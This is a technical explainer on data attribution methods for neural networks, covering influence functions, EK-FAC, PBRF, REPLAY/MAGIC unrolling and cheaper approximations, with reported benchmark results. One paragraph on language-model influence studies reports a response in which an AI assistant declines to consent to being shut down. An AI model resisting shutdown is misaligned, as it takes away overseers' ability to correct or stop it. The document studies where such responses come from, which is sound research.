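The damped Hessian of a network with millions of weights is too large to store. But automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, so iterative methods can solve $Hu=\nabla_\theta\phi$ without forming the matrix. *Conjugate gradients* treats the problem as minimizing $\tfrac12 u^\top Hu - u^\top\nabla_\theta\phi$ and chooses search directions so that no step undoes the progress of earlier ones. An exact solution can take as many iterations as there are weights, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. Each iteration requires a pass through all the training data.

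LiSSA, a randomized version of the Neumann series, uses only a few examples per iteration, and Koh and Liang found it much faster than conjugate gradients. Lorraine and colleagues compared the exact Neumann series with conjugate gradients on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Given enough tuning steps, the Neumann estimate was closer to the true direction, but conjugate gradients always had the smaller distance error. Lorraine and colleagues also found conjugate gradients unstable on larger networks. Both methods must repeat the whole procedure, often thousands of iterations, for each new measurement.

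The alternative is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. EK-FAC, the most widely used version for large models, makes several simplifications to obtain such a matrix.

The first is to keep only the *Gauss-Newton* part of the Hessian,

$$G = \frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}} J_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its weights and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This ignores the curvature of the network itself. With the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. Next, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.

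A block is still huge. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has a trillion entries. But the gradient for such a layer on one example is just a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. If $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent, the block factors into

$$G_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[ss^\top],$$

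where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so two matrices with a million entries each do the work of one with a trillion. This much is K-FAC. The "E" in EK-FAC stands for an eigenvalue correction: it keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, instead of relying on the independence assumption. Damping then just adds $\delta$ to each of these numbers.

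In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better attribution scores in small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. This wasn't a given, since the theory behind the formula doesn't hold for neural networks. Most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC's correction addresses. It isn't yet known whether the eigenvalues are also the main source of error in transformers.

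EK-FAC has an error that extra computation cannot remove, while the Neumann series approaches the right answer slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ASTRA, which combines the two by using EK-FAC to rescale each Neumann step so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. If the iteration starts from zero with suitable settings, the first step gives EK-FAC's answer, and a few hundred more steps improve it.

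ASTRA's predictions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC alone. Wang and colleagues also separated the solution by curvature and found that the flat directions are essential for good estimates. Increasing the damping until the numbers look stable therefore isn't safe, because it removes the contribution from flat directions that the extra iterations were meant to find.

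### A different question from retraining

Koh and Liang checked their predictions by removing examples and training again. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that hadn't converged after 500,000 iterations. With damping, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. That is impressive for a case that breaks the method's assumptions, but they retrained from the existing weights for 30,000 steps rather than from scratch.

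One application examined a classifier trained to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after 20 children were removed from the data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The classifier then made mistakes on many children in the test set. For one of those mistakes, the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The classifier's coefficients showed the problem much less clearly, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

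Larger networks did worse in later tests, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Training from scratch and continuing from the trained weights lead to different minima.
- Damping holds the weights near their old values.
- Continued training changes an unfinished model even if nobody removes any data.
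- The derivative is only a linear approximation to a finite change.
- The solver is inexact.

The first three sources dominated across the neural networks tested. Only the other two are actual calculation errors, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller.

The influence function therefore computes something accurately, and Bae and colleagues identify it as the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). This is the set of weights that minimizes

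$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\delta}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the final weights, $f$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the loss on the example to remove. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ penalizes any change in the model's prediction on training example $i$. For the usual losses, this is equivalent to training the model on its own predictions in place of the original labels. The objective asks for weights that do worse on one example while changing the model's other predictions, and its weights, as little as possible.

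At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is $\theta^s$ by construction, so it no longer matters whether the original training had finished. Applying the implicit formula to this objective gives the damped Gauss-Newton influence function, $(G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$, with no further approximation.

The rank correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of retraining, for networks trained on handwritten digits, were:

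| Network | From scratch | From the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are noisy, but the overall pattern is hard to miss.

Bae and colleagues argue that the new question is still useful because the PBRF can find mislabeled or unusually influential examples without predicting exactly how a retrained model would behave. They even consider influence functions more informative than retraining when a model is not fully trained, because the effects of extra training would obscure the effect of the example. This seems right for debugging. The PBRF is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a model would have learned to flatter without certain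 documents, since it keeps the model's other predictions in place, including any flattery already learned from those documents.

Their interpretation has become standard. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a classical remedy for the original formula's poor performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights data by influence scores to steer a model's internal activity, treats the damped formula as exact for this modified question.

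Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions differently. They prove that if the learning rate decays suitably and training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The loss doesn't have to be convex, but the proof needs several other conditions. On this view, influence functions describe how the distribution of possible models shifts, even if they predict any particular rerun badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge if training settles at a saddle point instead.

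This may also explain why Wang, Nguyen and colleagues got an LDS of 0.5 from retraining, while the table's correlations with retraining from scratch are near zero. The LDS tests large deletions, whereas those correlations come from single deletions, whose effects can easily be much smaller than other differences between runs.

### Influence functions for language models

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They measured the log-probability of a chosen response to a prompt. They fitted EK-FAC once per model, and could then solve for $u$ for each new response using only matrix multiplications.

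The remaining step was to compute the inner products, but computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would be as much work as pretraining. One shortcut was to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and response, but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared wording. The other was to compress the vectors $u$ for many responses to fit them all in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once. Grosse and colleagues used this second method to search at least 10 million sequences, a small part of the data. *LoRIF* notes that computing the training gradients remains a separate bottleneck however good the Hessian approximation is.

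In one of the responses, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-weight model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

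Influence was spread across many training sequences. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. For the eight responses plotted for the largest model, no single sequence had enough estimated influence to multiply the response's probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Surprisingly, a sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response.

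How far these results can be trusted depends on the PBRF, because retraining would have taken too much compute to use as a check. On small networks and the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and it used far less compute when there were several measurements. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also left out the attention layers and studied only pretrained models, although many of the responses came from a fine-tuned assistant. For those responses, the influential sequences are evidence about how the response became available to the model before fine-tuning, not about why the assistant gave it.

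### Choices that don't appear in the loss

The implicit formula captures a metaparameter's effect only through the training loss. Example weights and a weight-decay penalty appear in that loss, but the learning rate doesn't, so its mixed derivative is zero and the formula gives a derivative of zero. In the original two-source example, the true derivative with respect to the learning rate after 20 steps was 1.351.

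If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, the formula correctly gives zero for the learning rate's effect on the final weights, because the learning rate changes only how quickly the weights get there. But a network's loss has many minima, and the learning rate can help determine which one training reaches. Zero would then be wrong even for a fully converged model.

For the same reason, the formula can't capture the effects of the starting weights, the order of the data, the number of steps or Adam's averaging coefficients. Lorraine and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply straightforwardly to optimizer settings. Engstrom and colleagues treat the learning rate at each step as a separate metaparameter, so they have to differentiate through the training steps to get the derivative for each one.

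## Differentiating backward through the whole training run

*Unrolling* means differentiating through the training steps themselves, so it covers the settings that the implicit formula misses and doesn't need training to reach a minimum. It is difficult because it requires storing or recomputing every training state. Until recently, researchers could do this only for small networks and used approximations for larger ones.

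### One step backward

The procedure starts by fixing everything random in training, as in single-model attribution, so that running it again produces the same states. After that:

1. Train the model as usual to reach the final state $s_T$.
2. Compute the gradient of the measurement there, which is the last adjoint, $\lambda_T$.
3. Go through the updates from last to first. For each one, load the state $s_t$ and its batch, and form the number $\lambda_{t+1}h_t(s_t,z)$, treating $\lambda_{t+1}$ as a constant. The derivative of this number with respect to $z$ is the update's contribution to the metagradient. Its derivative with respect to $s_t$ is the earlier adjoint, $\lambda_t$.
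4. Add up the contributions.

Each call to the automatic differentiation software covers only one update. If the software were given the entire training program instead, it would record the result of every elementary operation. Engstrom and colleagues note that storing those results would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognizes handwritten digits.

The details depend on the optimizer. Let $g_t = \sum_{i\in B_t} w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$ be the gradient on batch $B_t$, with a weight $w_i$ on each example. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the state is just the model's weights $\theta_t$, and the update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t g_t$. For Adam, the state is $(\theta_t, m_t, v_t)$, where $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square:

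$$m_{t+1}=\beta_1 m_t+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=\beta_2 v_t+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}+\epsilon}.$$

All operations apply to each entry separately. (This leaves out weight decay and a correction that rescales the averages early in training.) The small constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ keeps the derivative of the square root from becoming extremely large when $v$ is close to zero.

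Adam's adjoint has three parts too, one each for $\theta$, $m$ and $v$. The parts for $m$ and $v$ are zero at the end of training, because the measurement depends only on the weights, but nonzero at earlier steps, because a change in either average affects later updates.

Leaving these parts out can ruin the answer. Take the earlier example with two data sources, but have each step follow a running average of the gradient:

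$$m_{t+1}=0.9\,m_t+0.1\,(\theta_t-w),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.1\,m_{t+1}.$$

After 20 steps from $\theta_0=m_0=0$, the derivative of the final weight with respect to $w$ is 0.882. An adjoint that tracks only $\theta$ gives 0.182. It includes only the 10% of each gradient that moves the weight immediately and omits the rest, which moves the weight over the following steps.

For both optimizers, we can collect all the routes by which the batch gradient affects the outcome into one row vector, $q_t$, the derivative of the final measurement with respect to $g_t$. For SGD it is simply $-\eta_t\lambda_{t+1}$. Step $t$ then contributes

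$$q_t\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

to the derivative for $w_i$, and the part of the adjoint that belongs to the weights changes by

$$\lambda^\theta_t=\lambda^\theta_{t+1}+q_tH_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. An example that appears in several epochs (passes through the data) collects a contribution each time.

Each step needs a *backward pass over a backward pass* to compute the term $q_tH_t$. This term equals the gradient of the number $q_t\,g_t(\theta_t)$ with respect to the weights, with $q_t$ held fixed. Since $g_t$ itself comes from backpropagation, the software runs an ordinary backward pass to compute $g_t$, records the operations in that pass, and then backpropagates through them. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

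### What it takes to store every state

A model with a billion weights, trained with Adam in 32-bit precision, has three billion numbers in its state, or 12 gigabytes. Storing the state at every step of a 10,000-step run would take 120 terabytes. A large cluster can write and read that much, but it is excessive for explaining one number about a small model, and the total grows with both the size of the model and the length of training.

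Fine-tuning can require much less storage. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so only those matrices and their running averages change from step to step. The frozen weights need to be stored only once.

### Running training in reverse

In 2015, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams tried to avoid storing states altogether. Their method, *reversible learning*, reconstructs each state from the one after it.

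We can reverse the averaged-gradient update above. We first recover the earlier weight from the state at step $t+1$, using $\theta_t=\theta_{t+1}+0.1\,m_{t+1}$. We then compute the gradient at $\theta_t$, subtract its contribution from $m_{t+1}$, and divide by 0.9 to get $m_t$.

Rounding makes this reversal inaccurate, because each division by 0.9 enlarges any error in $m$ by 11%. Where the loss is flat, nothing counteracts this growth, so after 100 steps the error is almost 40,000 times as large. Engstrom and colleagues note that the existing method handles this by storing weights in a fixed-precision format, which large-scale training doesn't support. Plain gradient descent isn't reversible in the first place. With a learning rate of 1, the original two-source example jumps straight to $\theta=w$ from any starting point, so the starting point can't be recovered from the final weight.

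### Checkpointing and REPLAY

If training is deterministic, a program can delete a state and recompute it later by rerunning training from an earlier saved state. Saving every other state, for instance, halves the storage but requires rerunning half the training steps. Computer scientists call this technique *checkpointing* or *rematerialization*. Griewank and Walther's 2008 textbook on automatic differentiation is a standard reference for it.

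Spreading the saved states further apart works better. In a run of 10,000 steps, we could save every hundredth state, which gives 100 checkpoints. Going backward, we load the last checkpoint, rerun the 100 steps that follow it while keeping every state, and differentiate through those steps. We then delete the states from the rerun and repeat the process from the previous checkpoint. We store at most 200 states at any time, and the reruns add up to about one extra training run.

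REPLAY, the algorithm Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea recursively. It divides training into $k$ segments and saves only the training state at the start of each. To go back through a segment, it divides that segment into $k$ smaller ones and saves the states at their starts, and so on down to single steps. The saved states form a tree with $k$ branches at every node, and REPLAY builds each branch only when the backward pass reaches it.

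In a run of 8 steps with $k=2$, the backward pass has to visit $s_7, s_6, \dots, s_0$, because differentiating update $t+1$ requires the state before it, $s_t$.

| Action | Steps rerun | States held | Adjoints found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from $s_0$ to $s_8$, saving $s_4$ on the way | none | $s_0, s_4$ | $\lambda_8$ |
| Rerun from $s_4$ to $s_7$, saving $s_6$ | 3 | $s_0, s_4, s_6, s_7$ | $\lambda_7, \lambda_6$ |
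| Rerun from $s_4$ to $s_5$ | 1 | $s_0, s_4, s_5$ | $\lambda_5, \lambda_4$ |
| Rerun from $s_0$ to $s_3$, saving $s_2$ | 3 | $s_0, s_2, s_3$ | $\lambda_3, \lambda_2$ |
| Rerun from $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 1 | $s_0, s_1$ | $\lambda_1, \lambda_0$ |

REPLAY deletes each state as soon as the backward pass is finished with it. It reruns 8 steps in total and never holds more than four states. (The count leaves out the forward computation inside each differentiated update, which every version of the method needs.)

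In general, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs the equivalent of at most $1+\log_k T$ training runs, besides the differentiation itself. For the model with a billion weights and 10,000 steps, these formulas give:

| Method | States stored | Storage | Training runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every state | 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k=100$ | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k=10$ | 40 | 0.48 TB | 5 |
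| REPLAY, $k=2$ | 27 | 0.32 TB | 14 |

The upper bound on training runs is loose, especially for small $k$. With $k=100$, the method is the same as using evenly spaced checkpoints, which needs about two runs, not the three the bound allows. Still, the smallest trees seem a poor choice, because going from $k=10$ to $k=2$ saves a third of the storage but requires far more rerunning.

None of this introduces any approximation. REPLAY computes the same sum as the version that keeps every state.

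### MAGIC and its tests

Ilyas and Engstrom built MAGIC on REPLAY, using the weights on the training examples as the metaparameters. One backward pass gives the effect of every example, and adding up the effects for any group predicts the result of removing that group. MAGIC computes an influence function by differentiating through the actual training run, rather than from the curvature of the loss at the end of it.

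Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on three kinds of training:

- A ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Training took 12 epochs with batches of 1,000, which makes 600 steps. The measurements were the losses on 50 test images.
- GPT-2, a language model with 125 million weights, fine-tuned for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia. The measurements were the losses on 50 other passages.
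- Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA on roughly 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. The measurements were the losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

In tests that removed a random 1% of the data and retrained with the same starting weights and batch order, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. On Gemma-2B it reached 0.97, while the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true values.

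The comparison is slightly unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC because they estimate how a training procedure behaves on average. But the gap matters to someone investigating one finished model.

MAGIC's accuracy declined as the deletions grew toward 20% of the data, as we should expect from a linear approximation. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that the method is "in some sense optimal" among linear predictors, since it is nearly perfect for small deletions. That seems right for datasets close to the original. For deletions of 20%, scores fitted to many models retrained without 20% of their data could in principle do better, but fitting them requires training all those models.

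The method also requires training that responds smoothly to small changes, and Ilyas and Engstrom altered some of their training procedures for that purpose.

### The cost per measurement

In practice, each measurement takes as much compute as three to five training runs. Measuring the 50 CIFAR-10 test images therefore took as much as 150 to 250 runs.

A backward pass takes so much compute that it beats finite differences only when there are more than a handful of metaparameters. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to tune a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10, but they advise against using it for settings that a simple search can handle.

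For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than either TRAK or EK-FAC. MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test images, while theirs stays roughly constant, so its speed advantage should disappear somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass can start from any weighted combination of the measurements' gradients and return the same combination of their scores, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's methods, MAGE and SPELL, use a few chosen combinations to estimate the scores for many separate measurements.

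### Precision, kernels and determinism

The researchers estimate that differentiating through a training run takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself, but this estimate is for their own setups. Teams that train large models have already heavily optimized their ordinary training, and much of that work doesn't carry over to differentiating through it.

One drawback is that the implementation by Engstrom and colleagues needs 32-bit operations, or Nvidia's close substitute for them, whereas large models usually train in 16-bit formats, which are faster and take less memory. If a developer trained the released model in 16 bits and then repeats the run in 32 bits to differentiate it, the metagradient describes the repeated run, which will have produced a somewhat different model.

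Ordinary training also relies on specialized programs, or *kernels*, for its most compute-intensive operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes a transformer's attention layers without writing out the full table of interactions between tokens. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues found no such kernels for differentiating through a backward pass, so they had to use slower general-purpose code.

Checkpointing works only if rerunning a step produces exactly the same state as the original run. Fixing the random seed isn't always enough, because a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may add them in a different order each time. Rounding then makes the sums differ in the last digit, and the differences can grow over later steps. To prevent this, the program has to use deterministic versions of these operations, which are often slower.

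CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so the program can't simply split the batch into pieces and add up their gradients. To fit the backward pass for batches of 4,096 pairs into memory, Engstrom and colleagues placed extra checkpoints inside each step and recomputed the model's internal representations of the images and captions in smaller groups.

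### An open-source implementation

MAGIC had no public code for about a year. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) then released the first open-source version in *Bergson*, a data attribution library developed mainly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Bergson includes a deterministic trainer and can give every token its own weight, so a user can see which part of a document mattered.

Large models don't fit on one processor, so several processors each hold a piece of the weights and exchange pieces during every step. The backward pass over a backward pass has to differentiate through these exchanges twice. Bergson makes this possible by modifying the machine-learning framework PyTorch at runtime.

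The library offers REPLAY's tree and a simpler method with evenly spaced checkpoints. According to Quirke and colleagues, the simpler method needs computation proportional to $N$ and storage proportional to $\sqrt N$ for $N$ training steps. Bergson's documentation page *MAGIC Attribution* instead gives $N\sqrt N$ for computation. The lower figure is correct if the program keeps all the states of a segment in memory while it works backward through them. The higher one would apply if the program restarted from the checkpoint for each state.

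Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

SOURCE approximates unrolling by dividing training into a few segments, and TrackStar is a compressed influence-function method designed for very large datasets. Reassuringly, a separate group with its own code got nearly the same result for MAGIC as Ilyas and Engstrom did. The group had to choose its own batch size, which the original paper didn't specify, and its own $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, a setting it describes as sensitive.

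Quirke and colleagues recommend using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. Outsiders who lack a model's training history can apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves. According to its *Limitations*, the Bergson library also can't attribute to the experts in newer mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

### The largest runs so far

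The largest model in a published MAGIC calculation appears to be one with 7 billion weights, also from Quirke and colleagues. Its developers had filtered biology-related hazards out of its pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of biosecurity text, and asked which tokens improved its score on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge. The run had about 1,000 steps, each using a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

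They then filtered out the most influential 10% of tokens and retrained. Test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10%. This is a more demanding check than the usual LDS because it removes the data scored as most influential. However, it doesn't show how accurately MAGIC predicted the size of the increase, and a method that needs less compute might have found many of the same tokens.

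Engstrom and colleagues had earlier described REPLAY as practical for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. In their large data-selection experiments, the backward pass didn't need to cover all of those steps. The data weights took effect at a single late step, which was step 2,800 of 3,125 for CLIP and 150 steps before the end for Gemma-2B. No earlier step depended on the data weights, so the backward pass could stop there and still be exact.

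The longest complete backward pass went through 30,518 steps and failed, with 44.7% of the scores infinite or undefined. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used Bergson to run it, as part of a study of how small language models learn arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. The model had 86 million weights, and the adjoint grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backward. At that rate, it takes roughly 20,000 steps to exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

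Lee and colleagues then limited the adjoint's size during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each value came from 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero.

Much shorter calculations worked on a model with 152 million weights. Each of four calculations started from a different saved checkpoint and differentiated through only 100 new training steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three of these windows and 0.86 for the fourth, which began when the model was just starting to solve the test problems. The windows used fresh data and batches eight times as large as the main run's, so their attribution scores don't cover the data that had produced the checkpoints.

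## Cheaper approximations to the full backward pass

For plain gradient descent, the adjoint at an early step is the gradient of the measurement multiplied by one factor, $I-\eta_t H_t$, for each later step. Computing this product exactly requires every training state and differentiating through the gradient computation at each one. Approximate methods reduce the computation by averaging the curvature $H_t$ over long stretches of training, estimating it from ordinary gradients, or leaving out the product. Researchers can also keep the exact backward pass but run it fewer times than there are measurements.

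### Averaging the curvature over a stretch of training

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) derived SOURCE from the sum that unrolling computes. SOURCE treats training as a few long segments, each with constant curvature.

Take a single segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Replace the Hessian at every step with its average $\bar H$, and the gradient of training example $i$ with its average $\bar g$. If batches are random samples from $N$ examples, example $i$ supplies on average $1/N$ of each step's gradient. Raising its weight slightly therefore shifts the model's weights by $-\tfrac{\eta}{N}\bar g$ per unit at each step, and every later step multiplies that shift by $I-\eta\bar H$. Adding up the steps gives a geometric series:

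$$\frac{d\theta_K}{dw_i}\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta\bar H)^j\,\bar g=-\frac1N\big[I-(I-\eta\bar H)^K\big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g\approx-\frac1N\big[I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, this multiplies the gradient by

$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

When the curvature is high or training is long, $F(\sigma)$ approaches $1/\sigma$, the implicit formula. When the loss is nearly flat, $F(\sigma)$ approaches $\eta K$, because the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move. The damped inverse $1/(\sigma+\delta)$ has the same two limits if $\delta=1/(\eta K)$. The derivation therefore justifies damping and gives a value for $\delta$, which researchers would otherwise tune by hand.

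This is the $\delta=0.5$ used earlier in the example with two data sources. At a curvature of 1, damping gave a derivative of 0.667, while SOURCE gives 0.865, which matches the continuous adjoint and is much closer to the true value of 0.878.

With several segments, the calculation goes backward through them and multiplies each segment's contribution by $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$ for every later segment. If we split the example into two halves of 10 steps, the second half contributes 0.632. The first half contributes the same amount multiplied by $e^{-1}$, or 0.233, for a total of 0.865 again. If the second half had five times the curvature, this multiplier would be only 0.007, and the first half would have almost no effect on the final model.

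Segments can also match stages of training, such as one dataset followed by another. An influence function can't separate the stages because it assumes that the final weights minimize the loss on all the data together.

SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate each segment's curvature and applies $F$ to each eigenvalue. Most tests used six checkpoints grouped into three segments, which takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with EK-FAC. A faster version averages the model's weights within each segment and takes about three times as much compute as the influence function.

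Bae and colleagues retrained models on random halves of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and measured the LDS. TracIn and Hydra ignore curvature.

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores from ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
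| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SOURCE also did best on almost every other task, including text classification and language modeling. The exception was CIFAR-10 with scores from ten models, but even there SOURCE was better at finding training images whose removal would make the retrained model misclassify a test image.

SOURCE's advantage was larger when training broke the assumptions behind influence functions. In one experiment, the models trained for only three epochs on data with many corrupted labels or target values, and influence functions did worse than even TracIn. In another, models trained first on digits rotated by some angles and then on digits rotated by a different angle, and the task was to attribute the final behavior to the first stage. In these harder settings, SOURCE typically did better with one model than the other methods did with ten.

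All of these models had at most 120 million weights. Bae and colleagues warn that curvature may change drastically during the pretraining of a large transformer, in which case SOURCE would need more segments and more compute.

SOURCE was much less accurate than MAGIC in Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2, so Bergson's documentation page *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* is generous in saying that SOURCE tends to be "somewhat less accurate than MAGIC". Some of the gap is expected because the test kept the batch order fixed, while SOURCE estimates an average over batch orders and doesn't use the exact steps at which an example appeared.

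### Estimating the curvature from gradients, or ignoring it

*SGD-influence*, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara proposed in 2019, keeps a separate factor for every step. It estimates that removing example $i$ from the update at step $t$ changes the measurement by

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\big]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

With exact Hessians, this is the full backward pass for plain gradient descent. In 2024, the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 weights.

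Wang, Song and colleagues, who defined the trajectory-specific removals described earlier, made the method faster. They replace each Hessian with the average of $gg^\top$ over the batch, where $g$ is one example's gradient, so they no longer need second derivatives. They also compute the product of factors separately from the measurement. If $P_t$ is the product for all the steps after $t$ and $\hat H_t$ is the approximate Hessian, then

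$$P_{t-1}=P_t\,(I-\eta_t\hat H_t),\qquad P_{T-1}=I.$$

One backward pass through the training run produces a vector $\eta_tP_t\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$ for each example. The inner product of that vector with the gradient of any measurement gives the example's effect on that measurement. But $P_t$ has a row and a column for every weight, so on a large model the method first has to project the gradients onto far fewer dimensions.

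*TracIn* drops the product altogether. Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan introduced it in 2020, and its practical version adds up gradient similarities over a few saved checkpoints:

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\phi(\theta_k)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta_k).$$

Each term in TracIn's sum estimates how much training on example $i$ would immediately move the measurement. The sum ignores how later training changes these movements. The fast version of *Hydra* instead compares the example's gradient at each step with the measurement's gradient at the end of training. It avoids second derivatives by treating every Hessian as zero, but it still has to store the weights from every step. Plain gradient similarity is simpler still, since it compares the two gradients at a single checkpoint.

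In the two-source example, these methods give quite different derivatives of the final weight with respect to the second source's share:

| Method | Derivative |
|---|---|
| Full backward pass | 0.878 |
| SOURCE with one segment | 0.865 |
| SGD-influence with curvature from gradients | 1.554 |
| TracIn or Hydra, using every step | 2.000 |

Without the product, each of the 20 steps contributes 0.1. The mixture at the first step then seems to matter as much as the mixture at the last, when it really matters about a seventh as much. The estimate also keeps growing for as long as training continues, although the true derivative never exceeds 1. (The example is harsh on fast SGD-influence. Its substitute for the Hessian works best when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's probabilities match the data, and here the loss is a squared error.)

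Despite its low LDS, TracIn has done well at finding mislabeled examples and choosing data for fine-tuning, as Bae and colleagues acknowledge. Those tasks need only a rough ranking of the examples.

### Matching the optimizer

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Deng and colleagues set out to measure how much this mismatch matters. They divide the error of such methods into three kinds:

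- *Config-level error* arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for example a different optimizer, learning-rate schedule or order of data.
- *Algorithm-level error* comes from approximations that make the calculation affordable, especially the assumption that the effect of a removal is linear.
- *System-level error* comes from rounding and from nondeterministic processors, and also affects actual retraining.

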